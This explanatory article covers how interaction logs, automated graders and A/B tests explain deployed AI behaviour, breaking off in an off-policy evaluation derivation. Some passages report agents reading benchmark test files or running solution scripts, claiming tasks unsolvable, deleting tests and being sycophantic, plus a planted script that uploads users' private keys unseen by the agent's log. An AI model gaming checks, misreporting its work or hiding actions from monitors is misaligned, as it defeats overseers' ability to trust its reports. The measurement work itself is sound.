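# How interaction logs and A/B tests are used to explain the behaviour of a deployed AI policy

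## Policies, environments and what a log records

Interaction logs are the records that a chatbot, a coding agent or a recommender system produces while people use it. An A/B test is a live experiment in which an operator randomly assigns users to different versions of such a system and compares the results. Developers and outside researchers use both to explain behaviour that appears after release, such as when a chatbot starts refusing more requests or a coding agent starts deleting the tests it should repair.

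Such a change is harder to explain than to notice, because a deployed system's behaviour depends on more than the model. Users choose what to ask, tools return text that nobody at the company wrote, and engineers keep changing the software around the model. Any of these can alter what the system does while the model stays the same.

### The loop

The terms "policy" and "environment" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent and an environment that take turns. At each step the agent receives some representation of the environment's state and selects an action, and the next state depends in part on that action. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action based on what it has received so far.

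A language model's context is everything it receives before acting: the system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), the earlier turns of the conversation, tool results and any stored memory. The policy gives each possible response a probability in that context, and the software draws one response at random according to those probabilities. The same context can therefore lead to a refusal one time and a full answer the next, even if nothing in the system has changed. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, found exact duplicates of prompts in public chatbot logs where one copy received a refusal and the other an answer.

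Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to repair a failing test. The harness is the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools and sets its defaults. It combines the request with the system prompt and any instruction file in the project. The policy responds with a command to run the test. The harness runs the command and appends it and the resulting error message to the context, and the policy acts again. From the second step on, the context contains the policy's own earlier output, so an odd early action can affect every later one.

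*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) describes the same loop as four repeating steps. The world changes in response to the last action, the world emits an observation, the agent updates its memory, and the agent draws an action based on its updated memory. Only observations and actions pass between the agent and the world, and a log can easily store these. The log doesn't record the state of the world, so the coding agent's log will contain the error message but not the server misconfiguration that caused it.

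### What a log entry holds

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) defines a log as any record that comes from using an AI system, including inputs, outputs, tool responses, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes. Logs vary considerably in how much of this they contain.

WildChat is a public collection of chatbot conversations from a free service whose users agreed to share their transcripts. *WildChat* (2024) reports that the service stored the text along with IP addresses and browser details. Each request contained the whole conversation up to that point, which let the researchers reconstruct conversations from single turns. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) reports that the log also gives the time of each reply to the second. The log includes the sampling settings for each message too. LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, lacks those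 settings, although its users could change the temperature (how much randomness enters the draw) with a slider. An analyst who finds two different replies to one prompt in that collection therefore cannot be sure whether they differ because of chance or because of a change in temperature. Kireyev notes that LMSYS-Chat-1M also lacks user identifiers.

Even WildChat identifies people only by a scrambled form of their IP address. An office may share one address, and one person may use several. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 3,099 addresses that looked like shared networks or unusually heavy use, along with their 677,000 conversations, but still treats its user-level results with caution.

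Coding agents leave much longer logs. In *AgentLogs*, Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) collected 635,886 agent sessions from public projects on GitHub, the code-hosting platform. Each log entry is a user message, a tool result or a piece of model output with its text, reasoning, tool calls and token count. Sessions with a non-empty log average 45.6 tool calls, none of which would be visible in the finished code change. The model's name is missing for 25.3% of sessions. The session record also often lacks the project's custom instruction file and the comment thread that prompted the work. These may appear in the log text, but Richards and colleagues warn that they can be hard to extract reliably. Two sessions might therefore differ because of an instruction that the analyst never finds.

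A typical entry in a recommender's log contains a user identifier, the time, the items on the screen, their order, and what the user did next, such as clicking, viewing for forty seconds or skipping. The context is mostly numbers that the system computes from the user's history. If the operator stores the click and discards those numbers, nobody can later reconstruct what the policy was responding to.

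### What it leaves out

All of these logs record only what happens inside the product. If someone follows a chatbot's advice about a lease and loses the flat, the transcript doesn't record the loss. The logs also don't record users' intentions. A conversation may end after one reply because the answer was perfect or because it was useless, and WildChat has no user ratings that might show which.

A log usually records only the response that the system sampled, and seldom the alternatives or their probabilities. A recommender's log, for example, may list the ten videos that appeared but omit the thousands that the system ranked lower. This omission is a serious problem when estimating what another policy would have done.

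Some interactions never reach the researcher. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of coding-agent logs, covers only developers who chose to install a logging tool and publish the results, and describes them as early adopters. WildChat's public release leaves out conversations that a filter flagged as toxic. Models refuse risky requests more often than other requests, so the refusal rate in that release is probably lower than the rate users experienced.

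### The behaviour-rate identity

The toxic-content filter changes the measured rate without touching the policy, and a short piece of arithmetic shows how. Sort the contexts that a policy meets into kinds, so that each context belongs to exactly one kind. Then:

behaviour rate = Σ w(k) × p(k), summed over all kinds k

Here w(k) is the share of contexts of kind k, and p(k) is how often the policy shows the behaviour in those contexts. The shares w(k) together make up the context mix. This is the law of total probability, and it holds for any behaviour and any way of sorting contexts into kinds.

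Take an invented chatbot that receives general questions and questions about drug doses.

| Kind of context | Refusal rate, both months | Share in March | Share in April |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 1% | 95% | 85% |
| Drug-dose questions | 21% | 5% | 15% |

In March the overall refusal rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21% = 2%. In April it is 0.85 × 1% + 0.15 × 21% = 4%. The rate doubled although the policy stayed the same. Perhaps more people asked about a medicine after it appeared in the news.

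When both parts move, the change in the rate splits into two sums. Writing w and p for March and w′ and p′ for April:

change = Σ [w′(k) − w(k)] × p(k) + Σ w′(k) × [p′(k) − p(k)]

The first sum is the contribution of the mix and the second that of the policy. Suppose that in April the developer also made the chatbot more lenient, so that it refused 14% of drug-dose questions instead of 21%. The overall rate would be 2.95%. It would still have risen by 0.95 percentage points, with the mix adding 2.00 and the policy taking away 1.05. An analyst with only the totals would conclude that the chatbot had become stricter. (The split depends somewhat on a convention: one can weight the policy's change by March's mix instead, and the two contributions then come out differently.)

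Even if the policy stays the same, p(k) can change when the mix of contexts within a kind shifts. For example, p(k) for drug-dose questions can rise if the questions concerned ibuprofen in March and opioids in April. Only when each exact context counts as its own kind does p(k) describe the policy alone. Long conversations almost never repeat exactly, so analysts have to group them, and with any grouping p(k) can still depend partly on the mix.

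Real mixes can also change much faster than the one in the example. In AgentLogs, requests for code review account for 35,080 of the 54,299 sessions between 24 November and 8 December 2025, and are rare outside that period. Richards and colleagues suspect that GitHub briefly recorded such requests as agent sessions. If so, a chart of almost any behaviour in those logs could jump in late November because of a change in what was recorded.

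### Three layers, and where to draw the line

A behaviour rate can shift because of changes in the model, the harness, the users or the outside world. A developer may retrain the model, sometimes without changing the product name. The harness may get a new system prompt or a shorter time limit for tools, or start trimming old turns from long conversations. Students may arrive for exam season, a website that the agent reads may change its layout, or regular users may learn which phrasings get them an answer (user adaptation). User adaptation complicates the explanation because the policy's past behaviour is one cause of the new mix of requests.

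The border between these layers is partly a matter of choice. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, which usually includes a robot's motors, but it also says the boundary can be drawn differently for different purposes. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers a pre-processing step that one researcher may count as part of the agent and another as part of the environment. Basic quantities of the theory, such as the value of a situation, then have no unique definition.

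The system prompt is a common example of a component whose classification depends on what is being studied. Someone studying the model would treat it as part of the environment, because it arrives from outside like any other text, while someone studying the service would treat it as part of the product, because every customer gets the model and the prompt together. The classification can vary even within one guide. Dubois and colleagues list the system prompt under "model configuration" for chatbots and under "agent setup" in their worked example with agents.

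Let H(u) be the context that the harness builds around a user's message u. The model's policy gives the probability of a response given H(u), and the service's policy gives the probability of a response given u. Rewriting the system prompt changes H, and therefore the service's policy, but not the model's. In the identity, this edit changes w(k) if the analyst's kinds are full contexts and p(k) if they are user messages. "The policy became more cautious in April" can be true of the service and false of the model, so such a claim is unclear until its author says which policy it describes.

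### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose a chatbot tends to end its replies with a follow-up question. Someone who asks why may want to know what triggers the behaviour. Perhaps it appears when the user's message contains no clear request. They may instead want to know which part of training produced it. Perhaps human raters preferred replies that ended with a question. Or they may want to know what purpose it serves. Follow-up questions keep people typing, so an operator who tracks engagement has a reason to keep the version that asks them.

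The distinction goes back to the biologist Nikolaas Tinbergen, who separated questions about the mechanism, development, function and evolutionary history of animal behaviour. In *Machine behaviour* (2019), Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues applied his scheme to machines. They stress that the answers complement each other, just as a bird's song can be explained both by learning and by the history of the species. For AI, *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) replaces the evolutionary question with one about the incentives that shaped the dominant models. A single product's log is of little help in answering that question.

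*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) uses "function" to mean what the system is optimised to do, which its makers state explicitly in the training objective. Rahwan and colleagues use it to mean the consequences that make some machines more common than others. The two can differ if, for example, training rewarded high ratings but the follow-up question stays in the product because it lengthens sessions. An A/B test can measure that effect, but the effect is a function in the second sense only if someone kept the question because of it. Logs are most useful for finding what triggers a behaviour, where the main difficulty is telling causes from coincidences.

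### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Déletang and colleagues distinguish three types of question that an analyst can put to data about an agent:

- An association is a statement about what goes with what: how often replies contain errors among prompts that happen to include the word "please".
- An intervention is a statement about what follows when somebody sets a feature: how often replies would contain errors if the analyst put "please" into every prompt.
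- A counterfactual is a statement about a case that has already happened: whether this particular reply, which contained an error, would have contained it without the "please".

An association in a log differs from the effect of an intervention when there is confounding, meaning that a hidden common cause makes two things vary together though neither causes the other. In a hypothetical log, beginners write "please" more often and also ask vaguer questions. Replies to beginners contain errors 20% of the time and replies to experts 10%, with or without the word. Half of all prompts come from beginners, but they write 80% of the prompts with "please" and 20% of those without it. Errors therefore appear in 18% of replies to prompts with "please" and 12% of replies to the others. Yet adding the word to every prompt, or deleting it from every prompt, would leave the overall error rate at 15%.

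Both calculations use the weighted sum from the behaviour-rate identity and differ only in the weights. The association weights beginners and experts by their shares of the prompts that contain the word, while the intervention weights them by their shares of all prompts. An analyst who knows which users are beginners can correct the association from the log by using the second set of weights. But logs seldom record whether a user is a beginner, and there may be other common causes that nobody has thought of.

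Counterfactual questions are even harder to answer. With a simulator, an analyst can reset the system to the moment in question, change one thing and run it again. Without a simulator, Déletang and colleagues note, the analyst has to rely on prior knowledge of similar agents and cannot check the answer against what would have happened.

Random assignment deals with confounding by giving each user a version at random, so that no user trait, recorded or not, is systematically associated with either version. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the difference in version is the cause.

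## Observational studies of logs

Random assignment requires an operator willing to run an experiment. Often there is only a log, and the question comes up after the behaviour has changed. In an observational study, analysts work with the existing log. They choose a unit to count, draw a sample, label each item for the behaviour, and compare the rates between periods, topics or groups of users. A difference between two rates may come from the policy or from any of these steps.

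### Choosing what to count

The rate of a behaviour in a log depends on whether it is measured per turn or per conversation. Suppose a chatbot invents a source in 2% of its turns, independently from turn to turn. A twenty-turn conversation then has a 33% chance of containing at least one invented source, compared with 2% for a one-turn conversation. If a new feature leads people to hold longer conversations, the rate per conversation rises while the rate per turn stays at 2%.

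The unit of analysis sometimes depends on the behaviour being studied. Dubois and colleagues note that a tool timeout is visible in a single tool result, while an inconsistency between two answers is visible only in the whole conversation.

The available data may also determine the unit of analysis. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers both Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and agents that customers build on its API. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish, but it has no reliable way to link customers' separate requests into sessions, so for their agents it analysed 998,481 individual tool calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of these calls. The share of agents that write code could be smaller, because an agent that edits files repeatedly makes many more calls than one that books a restaurant table.

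Sometimes analysts have to construct the unit of analysis themselves. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) studied 14.44 million requests that AI agents sent to a research search service. The log held each query, its time and the sender's IP address, but no session identifier. The researchers compared each query with the open sessions from the same address and added it to the one it best continued in meaning. They started a new session after a ten-minute gap. This gave 3.97 million sessions from 558 addresses, or about 7,000 per address. A few heavy clients could therefore shape any average, and treating the sessions as independent observations would make the margin of error far too narrow.

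This log also lacks the client's model, prompts and memory. Ning and colleagues found that the number of documents an agent requested hardly changed within a session, and suggest that many clients treat this number as a fixed parameter. If they are right, the harness rather than the model sets the number, but researchers cannot confirm this from the log.

### Drawing a sample

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a random sample of one million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from March and April 2026. Filtering for unique users left about 639,000. The filter keeps someone who writes every day from counting many times, so the resulting percentages describe users more than traffic.

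A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. Dubois and colleagues recommend oversampling rare but important categories, such as mental health crises that make up 5% of conversations. The analyst then has to correct for the oversampling when computing an overall rate. Suppose crises make up half the sample, and the chatbot answers badly in 8% of them and in 1% of other conversations. The rate in the sample is 4.5%. Weighting the two groups by their true shares, as in the behaviour-rate identity, gives 0.05 × 8% + 0.95 × 1% = 1.35%.

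Other samples are useful for finding problems but not for estimating how common they are. Dubois and colleagues suggest reading successful agent runs that took suspiciously few steps, since the agent may have found a shortcut. The share of shortcuts among those runs can't be used to estimate the share among all runs.

### Writing and validating a grader

People can read only a few hundred transcripts, so an automated grader has to label the rest. Dubois and colleagues built one to detect refusals in a cybersecurity test. They first searched for phrases such as "sorry" and "not able", but this missed refusals worded differently. They then used a language model to classify each transcript as showing no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal or persistent refusal. The model had to read the whole transcript because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. In early trials the model sometimes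 continued the hacking task instead of grading it, so they rewrote the prompt to make the grading task clear.

The researchers then compared the grader with human labels on 400 samples. Its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its flags that are right) and recall (the share of real cases it flags), was 0.998 out of 1. The comparison also turned up agents that abandoned a task by claiming it was unsolvable, and the researchers added these cases to the definition of indirect refusal. Such an edit slightly changes what the grader measures, so an analyst who wants to compare months has to grade the old months again.

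One researcher's labels were enough here because refusals are relatively easy to recognise. For sycophancy or tone, Dubois and colleagues call for several human raters. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) add that the human check should, where possible, be done on transcripts that were not used to refine the grader's instructions.

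Agreement between two graders is a weaker check. Ning and colleagues had two language models label 2,000 pairs of queries, and the models agreed on 95.15%. This shows that the labels don't depend much on the choice of model, but both models could make the same mistake.

An imperfect grader can still be informative if the direction of its errors is known. Anthropic's grader classified 73% of tool calls as having some form of human involvement. When people checked these classifications, they found that the grader was almost always right about calls it classified as having no human involvement, but that it sometimes identified involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds.

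### When false alarms outnumber the behaviour

Rare behaviours are harder to measure because a small error rate applies to a huge number of ordinary turns. Take an invented coding agent that deletes a test it should repair in 0.1% of its turns. The grader catches 90% of these deletions and wrongly flags 1% of all other turns. In a log of one million turns it produces:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
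|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with a deletion | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Other turns | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| All turns | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The grader reports a rate of 1.09%, almost eleven times the true one, and about 92% of its flags are false.

A standard correction works backwards from the flagged share. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in two steps. Let θ be the true rate, p the flagged share, q₁ the grader's sensitivity (the share of real cases that it flags) and q₀ its specificity (the share of other cases that it leaves alone). Flags come from real cases and from false alarms, so:

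p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. In the example, it gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.001, the true rate.

The formula recovers the true prevalence here because the example gives the exact error rates. In practice, the analyst has to estimate them from a human-labelled calibration set, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. If the analyst estimated the false-positive rate at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected estimate would be 0.21%, twice the true prevalence. At 1.1%, it would be slightly below zero. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) describes the same problem in medical screening, where the estimated prevalence is negative whenever the flagged share is smaller than the assumed false-positive rate.

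Labelling more turns reduces the uncertainty in the false-positive rate only slowly. With 1,000 labelled ordinary turns, the standard error of a 1% false-positive rate is about 0.3 percentage points, three times the rate of the behaviour itself. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take roughly a million labelled turns, as many as the log contains. Having people read a random 500 of the 10,890 flagged turns takes much less work. About 41 would be real deletions, which puts the number of real cases among the flagged turns at around 900, give or take 130. This sample doesn't include deletions that the grader missed, so the analyst still needs an estimate of the grader's sensitivity.

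A grader that misses most defects leads to an underestimate of how common they are. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that checks conversations of a commercial transaction agent and catches only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. A near-zero defect rate from such a grader is almost no evidence that defects are rare. If a grader of this kind reported defects in 10% of turns and never raised a false alarm, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%. The paper offers this range only as an illustration, because it applies a recall measured on defect patterns to a rate measured on turns.

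The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, also depends on both sensitivity and specificity. When it is close to zero, the grader's flags hardly depend on the truth, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the correction as unstable. The paper also considers an alternative that avoids the division. This method starts with the rate that people found in the labelled sample and adjusts it by a multiple of the difference between the grader's rates in the unlabelled data and in that sample.

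A margin of error has to include the uncertainty about the grader's accuracy. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a grader to decide whether items from two reviews of a scientific paper are similar. Its calibration set gave a sensitivity of 61 out of 70 and a specificity of 91 out of 94. The researchers drew papers at random with replacement, drew new error rates to reflect the small calibration set, applied the formula, and repeated this 10,000 times. The calibration set contained no pairs of human reviews, so they had to assume that the grader errs equally often on those, which they call plausible but untested.

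Every comparison over time relies on the same assumption. If the invented coding agent's users moved to projects with more confusing test files, and this raised the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.2%, the reported deletion rate would rise by 0.2 points. That increase is twice the true rate, even though the agent would be deleting tests just as often as before.

### Grouping conversations without reading them

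Analysts have to define what a grader should look for, and they don't always know. Companies also have good reasons not to let employees browse private chats. Anthropic built Clio (short for "Claude insights and observations") to address both problems. Anthropic describes it as a way of discovering patterns from the bottom up, in contrast to evaluations that require knowing the target in advance.

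*Clio* (2024) describes a system, also called Clio, that groups similar conversations. A language model first extracts short descriptions of each conversation, such as the task the user wanted done, with instructions to leave out identifying details. The system converts one of these descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other. A standard algorithm called k-means then groups conversations whose embeddings are close together. Another model names and summarises each group, and the system arranges the groups in a hierarchy, from broad categories such as writing assistance to specific tasks such as helping someone write a dark comedy.

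To protect privacy, Clio also removes groups with few conversations or users (fewer than 50 conversations, for example), according to *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from Clio's output. A final model scores each summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

These protections limit what analysts can learn. A strange behaviour that affects a dozen conversations may fall below the minimum and be left out of the results. Anthropic acknowledges in its autonomy study that tasks performed by only a small number of customers do not appear. Analysts also cannot open a private conversation to check its label. For the guidance study, Anthropic checked a small number of labels on conversations that users had sent in through the feedback button. Those conversations may be unusually good or bad, so the grader's error rate on them may differ from its error rate on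 other conversations.

Clio's groups can serve as the kinds k in the behaviour-rate identity, provided they stay fixed. If an analyst reruns the grouping each month, a conversation about rent may be grouped under "legal advice" in March and "personal finance" in April. The context mix would then appear to change even if people asked the same things.

### Failures that start in the environment

When an agent fails, its log may show that the task was impossible. Dubois and colleagues advise looking for such problems before drawing conclusions about the model. Researchers can see how much this matters in benchmarks, where each task has an official answer they can check.

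τ-Bench Airline tests customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to hold a conversation with it, look up and change bookings, and follow the airline's policy document. The usual score, pass^5, estimates the share of tasks that an agent would complete on all of five attempts.

Kirgis and colleagues examined the logs of 13 agents. They looked for tasks that agents completed less than 5% of the time and that stronger agents failed relatively more often, an odd pattern if the tasks are sound. Language-model graders then read the transcripts alongside the airline's policy and the official answer, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks to be flawed. The official answer broke the airline's policy in nine, the instructions were ambiguous in eight, and the other eight had database or grading errors. The simulated customer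 was clearly at fault in only a few tasks. In one it booked a new flight that the task didn't call for, and in another it confused the direction of travel.

Leaving out the flawed tasks raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%, so the agents must have averaged only about 1.6% on the flawed half. However, the search for flawed tasks began with low-scoring ones, and dropping those would raise the average even if they were sound. The correction therefore depends on the manual judgement that each task was broken. That judgement has some independent support, because a team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks and agreed with Kirgis and colleagues on 41 of the 50. The two language-model graders found nearly all the flawed tasks, but they flagged 35 and 33 tasks respectively, and between a quarter and a third of their flags were wrong.

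The logs also showed a difference between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, although their pass^5 was about the same. This difference would affect refunds at an airline whose customers argue more than the simulated ones.

### Actions missing from the agent's own record

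When a coding agent runs a script, its log contains one command, however many files the script opens. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) measured what such a log leaves out. They ran agents on an isolated virtual machine and recorded system calls, the requests programs make to the operating system to start other programs, open files and contact other computers.

In one of the researchers' tasks, an agent has to find the fabricated entries in a bibliography. In one run, the agent ran a short script that looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of scholarly publications. The agent's log shows a single action, while the system calls show 35 connections. In a second example, which they built as an attack, a script uploads the user's private keys and then performs the check that the task requires. The agent's log again shows one command, which finished successfully.

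Bühler and colleagues also looked at 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed every test. Two of the researchers independently read the reports, which listed the commands, files and network addresses for each run. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of the 88 combinations. In six of these, an agent had read the benchmark's test files. In 15 of the 88, including some of the same 16, an agent got the right result without using some or all of the guidance that came with the task, and in two of those 15 it ran the benchmark's own solution script.

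These were benchmark runs in one harness, so they don't show how often agents do such things on people's own computers, where recording every file access would also capture a great deal of private activity. System calls don't show why an agent opened a file, so the two readers went back to the agent's log when the purpose was unclear. Some harmful actions also look ordinary in the system calls. The security rules caught 14 of the 18 planted attacks that the agents carried out. In the four they missed, a script added a malicious address to a project's settings, a permitted change that would do damage only when someone later sent code there.

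Because some actions are missing from the logs, a deployed agent may have done different things in two runs with identical logs, which makes changes in its behaviour harder to explain. Suppose a helper script starts failing after a website update. The log may show the same command as before, followed by a different decision from the agent, and an analyst could easily mistake this for a change in the model.

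### Reading a trend in Claude Code

Anthropic's autonomy study measured the length of Claude Code's turns, meaning how long it works before it finishes, it asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

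The rise was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended purely on capability, each release should have produced a sharp jump. It infers that other factors contributed, such as growing trust among heavy users, more ambitious tasks and product improvements.

This argument assumes that a better model lengthens turns as soon as it comes out. But users may take weeks to discover what a new model can do, and they may not all switch on the same day. The rise could then be smooth even if capability caused all of it. The published curve is also a seven-day rolling average, which spreads any sudden step over a week. A jump of 20 minutes would still stand out, but several jumps of two or three minutes might not.

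Anthropic notes that a more capable model may also do the same work faster, which would shorten turns. If a release led users to assign longer tasks but also sped up the work, the two effects could cancel out on the chart.

A change in who uses the product could produce the same curve without any change in the model or in any individual user. Suppose that only heavy users ever have turns longer than 25 minutes, and that 5% of their turns exceed 25 minutes and 2.5% exceed 45. If heavy users account for 2% of all turns, the 99.9th percentile is 25 minutes. If their share grows to 4%, it is 45 minutes. The median would hardly move, which is also what Anthropic found. (These numbers are invented, and an influx of beginners would push the percentile the other way.)

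Anthropic says that its figure is the net result of such forces, which it cannot measure separately. For example, the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users doubled between January and mid-February. Anthropic suggests that the larger and more varied user base may be one reason, and that people may have returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Faster models could also have shortened the turns.

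The conclusion that the rise is "not purely" due to capability is probably correct, but the smoothness of the rise is weak evidence for it. It would be better to compare the same users' turns with the old and new models on the same days and on similar tasks. Even then, users might give harder jobs to the model they trust more.

Anthropic also concludes that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Part of its evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that this figure is only loosely comparable with turn length, because it is the time a person would need rather than the time the agent runs.

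The study also found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent, from approving each step to letting it run and stepping in when something goes wrong.

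This is a plausible case of user adaptation, but Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the setting, so some of the increase may come from people discovering that they can change it. The experienced users were also unusually active. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so they had to average almost five sessions a day to reach 750 by the study's publication in February. They may have been more willing to approve everything from the start. Following the same users over time would show whether they changed.

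The rise in interruptions depends partly on counting them per turn. If two users are equally likely to interrupt in any given minute, the one whose turns last longer will interrupt a larger share of turns. Measuring interruptions per minute of agent work would show whether experienced users step in more readily.

### Splitting a difference into mix and response

Anthropic's guidance study is about sycophancy, which it describes as agreeing excessively with a person's views instead of challenging them. A grader identified roughly 38,000 of the 639,000 conversations as ones in which people asked what they should do in their personal lives. A second automatic grader, also a Claude model, found sycophancy in 9% of these. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of guidance conversations, so they accounted for about a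 third of the sycophantic ones.

People also pushed back against Claude more often when discussing relationships, in 21% of conversations compared with an average of 15% in other domains. Across all guidance conversations, the sycophancy rate was 18% when people pushed back and 9% when they didn't. More frequent pushback might therefore explain why relationship advice is more sycophantic, and the published figures allow a rough test of this explanation.

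The method is the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, named after a demographer and two economists. It is the earlier split between March and April, with two groups A and B in place of the two months:

gap = Σ [w_A(k) − w_B(k)] × p_B(k) + Σ w_A(k) × [p_A(k) − p_B(k)]

The first sum is again the contribution of the context mix. Here A is relationship conversations, B is all other guidance conversations, and k records whether the user pushed back. If the overall rate is 9%, the rate outside relationships must be (0.09 − 0.12 × 0.25) / 0.88, or about 7%. The gap is therefore around 18 percentage points. The post gives the rates with and without pushback only for all domains together, so 18% and 9% have to stand in for p_B. The mix then contributes:

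(0.21 − 0.15) × 0.18 + (0.79 − 0.85) × 0.09 = 0.06 × 0.09 = 0.0054

More frequent pushback therefore accounts for about half a percentage point of an 18-point gap.

Pushback could have a stronger effect in relationship conversations than in the pooled data. If Claude were sycophantic in every relationship conversation with pushback, it would have to be sycophantic in about 5% of those without it for the domain's overall rate to be 25%. Multiplying the 6-point difference in pushback frequency by the 95-point difference between these rates gives 5.7 points. Even on this very generous assumption, the higher frequency of pushback would explain less than a third of the gap.

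The remainder may not show that Claude's policy treats relationships as a special topic, because "no pushback" covers many kinds of conversation. Relationship chats without pushback may include more one-sided accounts of an absent partner, while financial ones may include more factual questions. Anthropic suggests that hearing only one side makes it harder to stay neutral. If an analyst also sorted conversations by whether they contain a one-sided account, part of the remainder might turn out to come from the mix of conversations rather than from how Claude responds to each kind.

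The grader may also contribute to the gap, because it can miscategorise conversations, as Anthropic acknowledges. If it mistakes sympathy for sycophancy, and people talking about a break-up receive more sympathy, its false-positive rate will be higher in conversations about relationships. Estimating the error rates separately for each domain would show how much of the gap comes from the grader.

The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. If 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of other conversations include pushback, the overall share would be about 16%. Sycophancy rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without it would then give an overall rate of about 10%, not the published 9%. Rounding explains only part of this difference. The 15% may be a simple average across domains, or the rates may come from slightly different sets of conversations. The mismatch is too small to make pushback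 the main explanation of the gap.

It is less clear that pushback causes sycophancy at all. The comparison between 18% and 9% is an association, and the rates don't show whether pushback or sycophancy came first. Users have little reason to object when Claude agrees with them from the start, so the conversations without pushback may include many in which it had already given in. The true effect of pushback could therefore be larger than the comparison suggests. But the grader's criteria include whether Claude maintains its position when challenged, and Claude can't fail that criterion in a conversation where no one challenges it. This would make the association larger than the effect.

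Anthropic used these patterns to design training data and then tested newer models on reused conversations, but those tests provide a different kind of evidence from the original log. An analyst could still use the log to determine whether the sycophancy or the objection came first, since it stores the turns in sequence. The analyst could discard conversations in which Claude was sycophantic before the user's first objection, then grade only the replies after it and compare them with replies at the same point in conversations without an objection.

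## Estimating from old logs what another policy would have done

Off-policy evaluation uses an old policy's log to estimate what would have happened if a different policy had handled the same users. For example, developers can estimate whether more people would have solved their problem if a chatbot had always given long answers. The method holds the logged contexts fixed and changes only the policy, so a shift in the mix of contexts can't distort the comparison.

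The log contains only the outcomes of the actions that the old policy took. Developers can generate new responses to the old contexts, but they won't know how users would have reacted. Off-policy evaluation relies instead on logged cases in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would do.

### Reweighting logged outcomes

Take an invented chatbot that chooses at random between a long and a short answer. It gives long answers to 80% of novices and 20% of experts. The log covers 500 users of each kind and records whether they solved their problem:

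| Users | Long answers | Solved | Short answers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Experts | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| All | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 360 (72%) |

Long answers work better for both experts and non-experts. Short answers still have the higher raw success rate, 72% compared with 58%, because most of them went to experts, who succeed more often with either length.

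Similar reversals occur in real logs. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) examined Bing search pages that showed at least two prominent advertisements. Users clicked the second advertisement on 7.5% of pages where the system expected many clicks on the first, and on 6.2% of other pages. When the researchers also split the pages by the expected clicks on the second advertisement, the difference changed direction in both halves. They suspect that people who are shopping click more on every advertisement, but they warn that an unknown confounder could reverse the conclusion again.

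Reweighting corrects the comparison by using the probabilities with which the old policy acted. Let P(x) be the share of context x, old(a | x) and new(a | x) the probabilities that the two policies take action a in that context, and r(x, a) the average outcome. The new policy's average outcome is:

V = Σ P(x) × new(a | x) × r(x, a), summed over all contexts and actions

The logged actions follow the old policy, so multiply and divide each term by old(a | x):

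V = Σ P(x) × old(a | x) × [new(a | x) / old(a | x)] × r(x, a)

This is the average, over cases that the old policy generates, of the outcome times the ratio in brackets. An analyst can therefore estimate V from n logged cases:

V ≈ (1/n) Σ [new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / old(aᵢ | xᵢ)] × rᵢ

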